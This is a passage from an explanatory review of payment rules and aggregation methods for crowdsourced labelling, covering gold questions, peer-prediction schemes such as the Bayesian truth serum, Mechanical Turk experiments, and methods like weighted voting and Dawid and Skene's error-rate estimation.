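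They tested approval voting on Mechanical Turk with tasks on languages, animals and textures, each with more than 200 workers. They randomly assigned workers to four versions. Two versions had the same tick boxes, but one paid a fixed bonus and the other used the new rule. In all three tasks, these two groups differed significantly in how many options they ticked and how often the right one was among them. More than 40% of responses contained two or three options.

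The random assignment and shared interface make this a cleaner test of payment than the nine earlier tasks. However, the analysis treated every response as a separate observation even though each worker gave many, so it probably overstates the statistical significance. It also tested whether the groups differed but did not establish that the new rule led to better labels. Shah and colleagues left a method for combining this kind of answer to later work.

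### Hints instead of skips

Skipping leaves the requester with fewer answers. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Millionaire*, suggest helping unsure workers and then requiring an answer. They added a button that reveals a hint, such as a description of the Sydney Harbour Bridge's concrete pylons. On gold questions, a right answer without a hint keeps the bonus intact, a right answer after a hint reduces it, and any wrong answer cuts it to zero.

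The size of the reduction depends on *T*, which here means the confidence that a worker should have after reading the hint. For yes-or-no questions, a right answer after a hint multiplies the bonus by

(½ − *ε*) / (2*T* − 1), where *ε* = *T* − √(*T*² − ¼).

The experiments used *T* = 0.75, which makes *ε* 0.19 and the multiplier 0.62. Han and colleagues intend workers to answer directly if they are more than 69% sure (½ + *ε*) and to take the hint otherwise.

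The payments do not seem to produce that behaviour. A worker who is 65% sure can expect to keep 65% of the bonus by answering directly, but at most 62% after a hint, even if the hint gives the answer away. A worker with no idea of the answer gains by asking for the hint only if it is likely to raise their confidence above 81%. Workers trying to maximise their pay would therefore use fewer hints than the requester wants.

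Han and colleagues compared their method with a skip-based rule and an additive baseline in three tasks on Mechanical Turk. The table shows the share of questions that workers completed.

| Task | Baseline | Skip-based | Hint-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney Harbour Bridge photographs | 100% | 74% | 99% |
| Dog breeds | almost 100% | 58% | almost 100% |
| Speech transcription | 58% | 30% | 75% |

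The skip-based rule clearly produced too few answers in these tasks. With five to ten workers per question, hints produced more accurate majority votes than skipping or the baseline on the bridge and dog photographs. Hints cost about as much as skipping and less than the baseline.

Much of the benefit may have come from the information in the hints. No group could read them for free, so the experiment does not show whether charging for them improved the labels. Han and colleagues argue that the charge helps identify good workers, who should need fewer hints. Giving those workers more weight reduced the error from 17% to 12% on the bridge photographs with ten workers, but only from 4.5% to 4% on the dogs. There were just 30 bridge photographs, so the larger reduction amounts to one or two labels.

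For the speech task, Han and colleagues used keywords from automatic speech recognition as hints. If the software mishears a word, workers who rely on the hint may all make the same mistake, and a majority vote will not correct it.

### Bonuses for people who judge AI outputs

Companies that train AI systems pay people to compare two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. Gold questions are harder to write for this work because careful people can disagree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends gold questions that have an almost undisputed answer and look like the rest of the task. To find candidates, it uses a reward model, an AI system trained to predict which response people prefer, and selects the comparisons on which the model is most certain. On the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain, one such model agreed with the existing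 labels more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets.

The method is cheap, but it could reward people for matching an existing model's answers, even where the model is wrong. The paper suggests having experts check the selected questions. This check would be essential with double-or-nothing pay, because one mistake in the answer key would make a careful worker lose their whole bonus.

The paper also reports an experiment in which 90 people on Prolific each chose the safer AI response in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The gold questions looked like all the others for 45 people, while the other 45 saw gold questions that contained an instruction to select a particular response.

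Among people given the ordinary-looking gold questions, those who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, and the rest were 81.1% accurate. Among people given the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 7. The difference is small for a study of this size, since one answer out of seven changes a person's score by 14 points.

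The experiment also doesn't show that bonuses improve judgements, because everyone could earn one. Workers could not skip a pair, and the other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so workers had little reason to be unsure. The paper's theory calls for between a few dozen and a hundred gold questions, to measure quality reliably and make them harder to game. The experiment used only two, so someone tossing a coin would earn the bonus a quarter of the time.

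Checking answers against an expert's works badly when opinion is divided. If 70% of careful people would prefer the first response, two of them chosen at random will agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, barely more than the 50% expected from random answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking whether people are consistent with themselves instead. Someone with a settled preference should be much more consistent than someone choosing at random. A spammer who always picks the first response would also look consistent, unless the requester changed the order of the responses.

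Liu and colleagues also examine how a bonus should depend on the results of such checks. In their model, people choose how much care to take, and the company can observe it only through a limited number of checked answers. The company's shortfall is how much worse it does than if it observed care perfectly. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* with a bonus proportional to measured quality, where *n* is the number of checks, but only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with an all-or-nothing bonus. If these rates held exactly, going from 10 checks to 1,000 would make the shortfall 100 times smaller with the proportional bonus and about 17 times smaller with the all-or-nothing one.

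An all-or-nothing bonus does worse than a proportional one because workers can save effort by doing just well enough to pass. As the checks become more reliable, workers can safely aim closer to the pass mark. Although this analysis covers effort, not skipping, it supports the proportional form of the additive rule, which pays spammers much more than double-or-nothing does.

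## Paying workers for agreement with each other

A requester can compare workers' answers with each other when gold questions are too expensive, or when the questions are about opinions or private behaviour and there is nothing to check the answers against. Two people who look carefully at the same photograph should agree more often than two people who don't. Peer payment gives each worker a bonus based on how their answers compare with other workers' answers.

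The simplest scheme pays workers when their answers match. In an online game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004, two randomly paired players saw the same image and scored points when they typed the same label. Each player has to guess what a stranger will type, which may differ from what the image shows. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx. Few other players would know the species, so "lynx" is more likely to score. Von Ahn and Dabbish banned some common words, which forced players to find less obvious labels.

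### When the right answer is rare

Suppose a requester asks whether each of many photographs shows an owl. "Yes" is right for 10% of them, and workers also say "yes" 10% of the time. The photographs are difficult, so a worker who sees an owl expects another worker to say "yes" with a probability of only 0.4. (Workers who spot 62% of the owls and mistake 4% of the other birds for owls would produce these figures.)

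If a match pays one cent, a worker who sees an owl can expect to earn 0.4 cents by saying "yes" and 0.6 cents by saying "no", even though the worker has a 62% chance of being right about the owl. Workers who see no owl also do best by saying "no". If all workers choose the answer with the higher expected pay, they all say "no" and the requester finds no owls.

Workers also don't need to look at the photographs to earn pay for agreement. A worker who always answers "no" matches an honest worker 90% of the time, while two honest workers match each other 88% of the time.

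The requester can reverse this by dividing the reward for each answer by that answer's usual frequency. A worker who sees an owl now earns an average of 0.4/0.1 = 4 cents for "yes" and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 cents for "no". A worker who sees no owl expects another to say "no" with a probability of 0.93, and earns an average of 1.04 cents for "no" and 0.67 cents for "yes". Honest workers average 1.33 cents a photograph. Someone who gives the same answer every time averages one cent, so looking is worthwhile if the time it takes is worth less than a third of a cent. If the time is worth more, the requester can multiply all the payments by the same factor.

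Paying workers simply for agreeing works well enough when they expect their own answer to be the most common one among their colleagues. That is plausible if owls, falcons and parrots are about equally common and fairly easy to tell apart. This payment scheme fails when one answer is usually right and workers are unsure of the exceptions, and those exceptions may be the cases the requester is paying to find.

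### Four ways to pay for more than matching

Each of the four main rules is meant to make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that a worker who expects the others to be honest earns most by being honest too. No peer payment can make honesty the best choice regardless of what the others do, because the pay always depends on their answers. There are usually other equilibria, including ones in which everyone gives the same answer whatever the photograph shows.

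Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a rule called peer prediction. The requester uses one worker's answer to forecast what a second worker will say about the same item, then pays the first worker according to how good the forecast was. One version pays

*k* + *m* × ln *g*(second worker's answer, given the first worker's answer),

where *g* is the forecast probability, *k* is a constant that keeps the payment positive and *m* sets how much is at stake. In the owl example, an answer of "yes" leads to a forecast of 40% for another "yes", and "no" leads to a forecast of 7%. With *k* = 3 and *m* = 1, the worker who sees an owl expects 2.33 cents from "yes" and 1.88 from "no". Workers don't have to do this calculation, but they have to trust the requester to do it properly. The requester must know how common owls are and how often workers recognise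 them, and the workers must share those beliefs. Past tasks might supply the figures, though not for a new kind of question.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also published in 2004, gets the missing information from the workers. Each of them gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. An answer *a* then scores

ln(*x*ₐ / *y*ₐ),

where *x*ₐ is the share of workers who gave it and *y*ₐ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. Answers score well if they are more common than people expected. Workers also receive a score for their predictions, the sum over all answers of *x*ₐ ln(*p*ₐ / *x*ₐ), where *p*ₐ is the worker's own prediction. This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

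Suppose 40% of a large group see an owl in a photograph and answer "yes". They predict that 40% of the group will say "yes", while the others predict 7%. The geometric mean of these predictions across the group is about 14%. "Yes" scores about 1.0 because it is more common than predicted, and "no" scores about −0.3 even though most workers chose it. The rule assumes that workers start from the same beliefs. The original version needs a large group, though later ones work with two or three people. The rule also doubles the number of questions, because workers must predict the group's answers as well as give their own.

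In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh took another approach, which uses several items per worker. In a simple form, two workers gain a point if they agree on a photograph they both saw, and lose a point if their answers to two different photographs agree. The expected payment is therefore

P(agree on the same photograph) − P(agree on different photographs).

Honest workers in the owl example give the same answer 88% of the time when they judge the same photograph and 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²) when they judge different ones, so they earn an average of 0.06 points. If everyone always says "no", both rates are 100% and the payment is zero. The rule assumes yes-or-no questions, workers who share the same starting beliefs and are right more than half the time, and a set of similar items.

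*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this to questions with more than two answers, with a rule called correlated agreement. The rule rewards two workers when their pair of answers occurs more often on the same item than on different items. If workers often confuse owls with falcons, "owl" and "falcon" may count as agreeing. Workers still earn more by looking at the item than by answering blindly, but they may earn nothing extra for telling the two birds apart.

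The fourth rule, the peer truth serum, divides the reward by frequency as in the owl example. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, define the payment for answer *a* as

*c* / *R*(*a*) if another worker gives the same answer, and zero otherwise.

*R*(*a*) is the published frequency of that answer in earlier tasks, and *c* is a constant. Workers must initially believe the published frequencies. A worker who sees an owl must also raise their estimate of how likely others are to say "owl" by a larger proportion than their estimate for any other answer. This is a weaker requirement than expecting "owl" to be the most common answer.

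The table compares the average payment per photograph when everyone is honest with the payment when everyone gives the same answer. Each rule has its own scale, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Everyone honest | Everyone gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.88 | 1 |
| Peer prediction | 2.71 | 2.93 (all "no") |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0 | 0 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.06 | 0 |
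| Peer truth serum, published frequencies | 1.33 | 10 (all "yes") |
| Peer truth serum, frequencies from the current batch | 1.33 | 1 |

The Bayesian truth serum gives zero in both cases because the two parts of the score cancel out across the group. The peer truth serum with published frequencies has the most lucrative empty equilibrium, in which everyone reports the rarest answer. Faltings and colleagues acknowledge this but think crowd workers would find it hard to arrange. They suggest calculating the frequencies from the current batch and keeping them secret, which removes the gain.

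Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, if every worker swapped "yes" and "no", they would still earn as much as honest workers. A crowd seems unlikely to do this by accident, and a few gold questions would expose it. Always choosing the most common answer is a much more natural habit, so a rule that pays nothing for it solves most of the practical problem.

### A false hint about a photograph

Workers who share a mistaken expectation can all be wrong in the same direction. Faltings and colleagues created such an expectation in some Mechanical Turk workers before they counted the phones, cameras, camcorders and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. These workers read that earlier images had contained 60 devices on average, but the right number for this photograph was 34. Other workers read that the average was 34, and some received no hint.

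The flat payment was five cents. The other schemes paid one cent plus a bonus, and the researchers aimed for an expected total of about five cents. The plain agreement scheme paid a four-cent bonus if a worker's count was within one of another worker's. A simplified peer truth serum paid six cents for a match, but only one cent if the matching count was close to the current average. The table shows how far the workers' average count was from 34.

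| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Plain agreement | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

When the hint was false, the peer truth serum reduced the error by 85% compared with flat pay, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.009). Its advantage over plain agreement was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). When the hint was true, lower pay for answers near the average could have pushed workers away from the right count, but the error was no higher than under the other schemes.

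There are good reasons not to rely on the 85% figure. All the workers counted objects in the same photograph, and the schemes ran one after another, without randomization. Faltings and colleagues also tried a flat payment of one cent, to check whether the advertised price had attracted different workers. With the false hint, the error in this group was 2.84, about half the error at five cents and lower than under plain agreement. The peer truth serum still did better than the one-cent group, but much of its apparent improvement disappears in that comparison.

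The Bayesian truth serum did worst in two of the three columns. More than a quarter of the workers paid this way found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes, and the share who thought the instructions were clear fell from 95% to 78%. Having to predict other people's answers seems to have confused them.

Paying for plain agreement seems to work better in tasks without a misleading hint. Faltings and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 words. A bonus for matching a randomly chosen fellow worker improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the known answer did. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 schemes and also found better results with payments that made workers think about others' answers. In those tasks, no single wrong answer stood out as the one others would probably give.

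### Workers who learned to coordinate

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether Mechanical Turk workers would find the empty equilibria. Their game picked one of two houses, and each player secretly received a sweet from it and told a clown which kind it was. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Players did not know which house the game had picked, so their own sweet was a clue to what the others had received. The clown could not check their claims, and the instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet.

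In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds, and each player's claim was compared with one other player's. If both claimed M&M's, each earned $1.50, and if both claimed gummy bears, each earned $1.20. If their claims differed, each earned 10 or 30 cents. Players received $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average earnings per round. Honest players could expect a bonus of 91 cents.

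The share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's regardless of what they had received rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. Only 5% of groups ended up honest. Players could not talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. When Gao and colleagues paid $1.50 for either kind of match, to make it harder to settle on one answer, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

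Two further versions tried to prevent this behaviour, using groups of four and basing each player's payment on the claims of all the other players. The first removed the equilibria in which everyone makes the same claim. The second kept them but paid only 15 cents for them, compared with an expected 50 cents for honesty. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) also uses the second idea, calculating payments that make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. In the experiment, both changes stopped nearly all groups from agreeing on a single answer, but no group settled on honesty. More than half the players in the first version answered almost at random, possibly because they could not work out what the payments rewarded.

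Players who received a flat 90 cents a round were much more honest. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, although nothing stopped them from lying.

The game gave flat pay an important advantage, because players knew which sweet they had without any effort. Workers labelling photographs have to look at them, and a peer bonus might give them a reason to do that, but flat pay does not. The same players also stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, which gave them time to learn each other's habits. Workers on ordinary tasks rarely see their colleagues' answers, so they would find it harder to coordinate on an arbitrary answer. But they could still coordinate without practice on an obvious one, such as "no owl" when most photographs don't contain an owl.

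### The threat of a truth detector

Much of the research on the Bayesian truth serum concerns honesty rather than effort. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times and report the results, and paid an extra cent for each reported head. A random group also read that an algorithm from researchers at MIT would measure how truthful they were, and that the top third would receive 50 cents. Tails made up 43% of the reports without this message and 47% with it. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails, so the message removed more than half of the apparent cheating.

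In a second experiment, about 3,000 workers rolled dice, reported the results and earned more for higher numbers. As in the first experiment, the reports of workers who read the message looked more honest. Another group read the message and could also see the current truth-serum score beside each option. Compared with workers who only read the message, this group reported five-roll totals that were significantly closer to those of a fair die, but their individual rolls were not significantly closer. In a third experiment, workers named their own price, from 10 cents to $1, for a quiz on state capitals. Fewer asked for the full dollar under either form of the truth serum, but nobody knows what honest prices would have looked like.

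These results are good evidence that the message changed behaviour, but poor evidence that the formula works. Frank and colleagues did not explain how the score worked, and they accept that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may explain the effect. The truth serum also relies on each worker's observation being a clue to what others will observe. Seeing an owl is such a clue, but a worker who flips tails in the coin task learns nothing about other people's coins. Finally, the workers who saw live scores could have chosen the option with the best score without becoming more honest.

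Lehmann calls this approach the intimidation method and finds that it has been tested far more often than the payment rules themselves, usually with good results. But the claim that honesty will maximise a worker's pay may be untrue, since it depends on everyone else being honest. Workers who found out it was untrue could stop believing requesters' instructions.

An experiment by Weaver and Prelec comes closer to testing the formula. People said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. In one version, nobody told them that honest answers would earn more, but they saw their truth-serum score after each answer. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. They seem to have learned from the scores. A worker doing a single short HIT would have no chance to learn this way.

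### Simpler bets on other people's answers

Several newer rules are designed to make the incentive easier to understand. In a Bayesian market, which Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017, answering "yes" amounts to buying an asset whose payout depends on the share of people who say "yes". Suppose the asset in the owl example has a price of 20 cents and would pay a dollar if everyone said "yes". A worker who sees an owl expects it to pay 40 cents and buys, while one who sees no owl expects 7 cents and sells. Peer betting is a closely related rule.

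Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested peer betting with the payments fully explained. Participants had to pick the right box of coloured marbles out of two. Before choosing, they could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from the right box as a clue. According to Lehmann, people with a peer bet did more of this work than people on fixed pay, but less than people betting on the true answer. Those who did the extra work also chose more accurately. This is the clearest evidence that peer payment can increase effort when information takes work to get, a case the game with sweets did not test.

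The results outside that task are mixed. In a second study, peer betting led 10% more people to admit breaking safety guidance on infectious disease, but participants said they understood the task less well. Another 2025 study, by Baillon, Tereick and Wang, found that a Bayesian market made no difference to honesty compared with fixed pay.

Requesters can also compare a worker's answers with a group's combined answer, which one careless member is less likely to spoil. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned payment rules to 1,284 people on Prolific who made ten forecasts. Participants whose pay depended on predicting the forecasts of a separate expert team were significantly more accurate than those without an incentive. They were not significantly less accurate than participants judged by the real outcomes. As Lehmann points out, the participants probably regarded the experts' forecasts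 as close to the truth. They might have behaved differently if they had been compared with other Prolific participants.

Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found a similar improvement in forecasts of unlikely events when they scored people against a combined forecast. That result is encouraging for rare answers, although workers who have to choose "yes" or "no" can't give a probability of 10%, as a forecaster can.

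Researchers can compare more payment rules by running them on existing answers. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, did this with three million of students' assessments of each other's work on the edX online-course platform. Such a simulation can show how much payments would vary and how much more an honest student would earn than a lazy one, but not how students would have marked if the payments had been real.

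Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment rules and concluded that requesters should not adopt them yet, because the evidence is thin and few workers would understand how they are paid. That seems right for the more elaborate rules, but paying for plain agreement is easy to explain and less risky when the possible answers are roughly equally common. For rare answers, the best-supported option is a simplified frequency-weighted bonus, though the evidence for it comes from only one photograph.

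### Rewards for correct minority answers

All these rules pay people for agreeing with somebody. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, instead propose paying only people who are right when most others are wrong. They study collective prediction, such as forecasting an election, where everyone may rely on the same few sources of information, so that a large crowd knows little more than one person.

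Betting markets already pay more for correct predictions that few others make. *A simple reward system could make crowds a whole lot wiser* (Mann, 2017) describes a simulation in which correct forecasters shared a fixed reward, so each received more when fewer were right. They still concentrated on a small part of the available information. An obscure source might have helped the group, but it helped the person using it too rarely to be worth finding. When the simulation rewarded only correct minority predictions, forecasters spread out over more sources and the majority was right more often, especially when many factors influenced the outcome. Mann argues that a person who joins an existing majority can't change the group's decision, so there is no need to pay for that vote.

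Mann and Helbing's proposal is theoretical, and it cannot replace peer payment because somebody has to find out who was right. A requester on a crowd platform could apply it to gold questions, but on easy ones it would give workers a reason to choose answers they think are wrong. A worker who is 90% sure that a photograph shows an owl, and expects most others to say so, would earn nothing for correctly answering "owl", but answering "falcon" would pay off one time in ten. The model is mainly about where people look for information, and a worker with a single photograph may have nowhere else to look.

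A smaller reward for being different avoids this. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) models people who decide one after another and can copy earlier choices. Adding a little competition to a reward for being right usually improves the majority's decision, because people rely more on their own knowledge. Each person is right slightly less often, however. The reward must still depend on accuracy, or people will look for an opinion that nobody else holds. For the owl photograph, a requester might pay five cents for a right answer to a gold question and two more if most workers got that question wrong. The worker who is 90% sure would then expect at least 4.5 cents from "owl" and at most 0.7 from "falcon".

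## What guessing and skipping do to the combined answer

A payment rule affects how many guesses and skips a requester receives. Their effect on the final label also depends on how much the guessers know and how the requester combines the answers.

### How much one answer is worth

The usual unit of information is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. An answer from a worker who is right with probability *p* then carries

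1 − *H*(*p*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H* is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains once the requester has the answer.

| Worker's accuracy | Information in one answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

A blind guess carries no information, and a guess based on slight knowledge carries very little. It takes at least 18 answers at 60% accuracy to carry as much information as one answer at 90%. In practice it takes more, because answers to the same question partly repeat each other and a majority vote ignores how close the result was. A majority vote needs about 40 workers with 60% accuracy to be right 90% of the time.

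When a worker skips a question, the requester loses whatever information the guess would have carried. In Brown and Pope's experiment, that loss was large if the Mechanical Turk workers knew most of the answers they withheld by responding "don't know", and zero if they would have guessed at random.

### Counting every vote equally

Suppose 11 workers say whether a photograph shows an owl. Three of them know, and the other eight guess by tossing a coin. A correct majority needs six votes, so at least three of the eight must guess correctly, which has a probability of 219/256, or about 85.5%. If the eight skip the question instead, the majority answer is always correct.

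The choice is harder when nobody is certain. In the table below, three workers are each right 80% of the time, and the accuracy of the other eight varies. All the workers err independently. In the last column, answers from more accurate workers get more weight, by a method explained in the next section.

| Accuracy of the eight | The eight skip | All 11 vote equally | All 11 vote, weighted by accuracy |
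|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.6% | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| 60% | 89.6% | 86.3% | 90.7% |
| 70% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% |

At 60% accuracy, the eight have useful knowledge, but an equal vote does better without them. In this particular crowd, they begin to help only when their accuracy passes about 63%. If the three better workers had never seen the photograph, a vote of the eight at 60% would be right 71% of the time (with ties settled at random), while a rule that made them all skip would leave the requester with no label.

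These calculations depend heavily on workers answering independently. If the eight all rely on the same misleading marking and always give the same answer, they outvote the other three, and the label is right only 60% of the time. Workers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's answers. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) asked nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers up to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. Crowds whose members saw the current consensus before answering did worse than crowds whose members answered alone.

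### Weighting votes by accuracy

An independent answer from a worker with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying odds, so the best weight for each vote is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This gives a weight of 1.39 at 80% accuracy, 0.85 at 70%, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%. In the earlier example of two 60% workers who said "owl" and one 80% worker who said "falcon", the "owl" votes total 0.81 and lose to the "falcon" vote at 1.39. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts against the answer they chose. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) traces optimal weighting of this kind to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush.

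When votes are weighted correctly, answers from workers with partial knowledge never make the label worse, and blind guesses only waste money. The best answering threshold therefore depends on how the requester will combine the answers. It should be fairly high if the requester will count votes equally and expects a few workers to know much more than the rest. If the requester can weight votes well, it should be only a little above chance, because a higher threshold loses information.

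Finding the right weights is difficult, however. A worker whose true accuracy is 60% will get at least four of five gold questions right about a third of the time, and so appear to be at least 80% accurate. A worker who gets all five right would receive an infinite weight if the requester treated that score as the worker's true accuracy.

The requester could instead ask workers how sure they are of each answer. Accurate reports should help, because they separate answers that are 80% likely to be right from those that are 60% likely. The evidence for asking is weak, though. Simoiu and colleagues cite several studies in which a plain majority or median did as well as confidence-weighted and other complex methods. In Li and Varshney's 2017 model, asking for confidence brought no improvement when workers could already skip questions.

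Simple aggregation works well. In Simoiu and colleagues' experiment, the crowd's answer to a typical question was more accurate than about 65% of the individual answers. Over a whole topic of 20 questions, the crowd beat about 85% of individuals, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

### Guesses inflate rare answers, and skips can hide them

A requester may want to know how many photographs show an owl rather than which ones do. Suppose 2% of them do, and 10% of all the answers are coin flips while the rest are correct. The share of "yes" answers is then

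0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%,

more than three times the true figure. About 72% of the "yes" answers are false. Buying more answers of the same quality makes the estimate more precise but leaves it just as far from the truth. The bias is largest for rare answers and disappears when half the photographs show an owl.

Majority voting removes most of the error in photograph labels. With three answers for each photograph and independent guesses, the estimated share of wrong labels falls to 2.7%. Careless answers do more damage to surveys, because researchers cannot take a vote on a question such as whether someone has a rare illness, which only that person can answer.

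The researcher could subtract the expected number of false answers. If a share *g* of the answers are coin flips, the corrected estimate is (observed share − *g*/2) / (1 − *g*), which recovers the true 2% when *g* is 10%. But small errors in *g* change the estimate a lot. If the researcher assumes that *g* is 12%, the estimate falls to 0.9%, and if they assume 8%, it rises to 3.0%.

Skipping can bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because the remaining answers come from easier questions and more confident workers. Suppose 10% of the photographs show an owl, and workers skip 40% of those, because the owls are hard to see, but only 10% of the others. Even if every answer they give is correct, owls make up only 6.9% of the answered photographs, which is nearly a third below the true share.

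Showing skipped photographs to other workers can fix much of this. If workers skip independently of one another, the share rises to 9.4% when up to three workers see each photograph. The improvement will be smaller if the same owls are hard for everyone.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Doctors faced a version of this problem before crowd work existed, since several of them might record different answers for the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their method became one of the standard ways to combine crowd labels. For bird photographs, it works as follows:

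1. Start with the votes. If two of three workers say "owl", treat the photograph for now as two-thirds likely to be an owl.
2. Estimate how common each bird is, and how each worker labels each bird. For example, find the share of probable owls that a worker called "owl", "falcon" or "parrot". A photograph that is two-thirds likely to be an owl counts as two thirds of an owl.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probabilities for each photograph.
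4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures hardly change.

In step 3, the probability that the true label is *k* is proportional to

*π*ₖ × the product, over all workers who answered, of *e*(*answer* | *k*),

where *π*ₖ is the estimated frequency of label *k* and *e*(*answer* | *k*) is how often that worker gives that answer when the truth is *k*. Researchers call the table of these rates a worker's confusion matrix.

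The owl workers from the discussion of peer payment show why the full table can matter more than a single accuracy figure. They spot 62% of owls and mistake 4% of other birds for owls, and owls appear in 10% of photographs. Suppose two of five such workers say "yes". The two possibilities have weights of

owl: 0.1 × 0.62² × 0.38³ = 0.0021

no owl: 0.9 × 0.04² × 0.96³ = 0.0013

so the photograph probably shows an owl, with a probability of 62%, although most workers said "no". Missing an owl is a common mistake here and imagining one is rare. A rule that accepts two "yes" votes out of five finds 93% of the owls, against 72% for a majority vote, and labels 1.5% of the other birds as owls.

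A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) gave a similar result. With three to seven annotators per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more of the labels than majority voting when no annotator was adversarial. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. The simulated annotators behaved much as the method assumes, so real gains could be smaller.

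### Why agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem odd that anyone can measure errors without knowing the right answers. The information comes from how often workers agree. Suppose workers A and B answer yes-or-no questions, err independently, and are right with probabilities *a* and *b* whatever the true answer. If they agree on a share *g* of the questions, then

2*g* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

With a third worker, C, the requester has enough equations to solve for each worker's accuracy. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then (2*a* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

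The equations have a second solution, in which A is right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, because agreement alone cannot distinguish a crowd that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong. Starting from the majority vote leads the method towards the first solution, which is more likely to be correct on most questions but not on a trick question.

Gold questions give the method a safer starting point. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled video clips, the researchers fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used it to set each annotator's initial error rates. The method's other weakness is that it assumes workers make errors independently. If worker B copies worker A, the two always agree, and the method may rate both as experts. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that colluding workers are especially damaging to methods that make this assumption.

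Dawid and Skene's method also needs enough answers per question. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) tested it on a dataset in which workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. With two answers per question, the method was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for majority voting. With five, it was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% for majority voting.

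### Hard questions and lucky guesses

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a worker is equally likely to make a given mistake on every owl. Test theory, which examiners use to compare questions and candidates, offers a more realistic alternative. In one common version, the probability that a worker answers correctly is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *σ*(*α*(*θ* − *β*)),

where *θ* is the worker's ability, *β* is the question's difficulty and *α* describes how sharply the question separates able workers from others. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and equals ½ at zero. The guessing parameter *c* is the accuracy that even the weakest worker would have. If *c* is one third and a worker's ability matches the difficulty, the worker has a 67% chance of being right.

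Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fitted item response models to six crowd datasets without the answer keys and compared the results with those of models that had the keys. The models without the keys recovered workers' relative ability well on five of the six datasets. The guessing parameter was the hardest to recover. It is therefore easier for a requester to tell which workers are better than to tell how many of the right answers to a particular question were lucky guesses.

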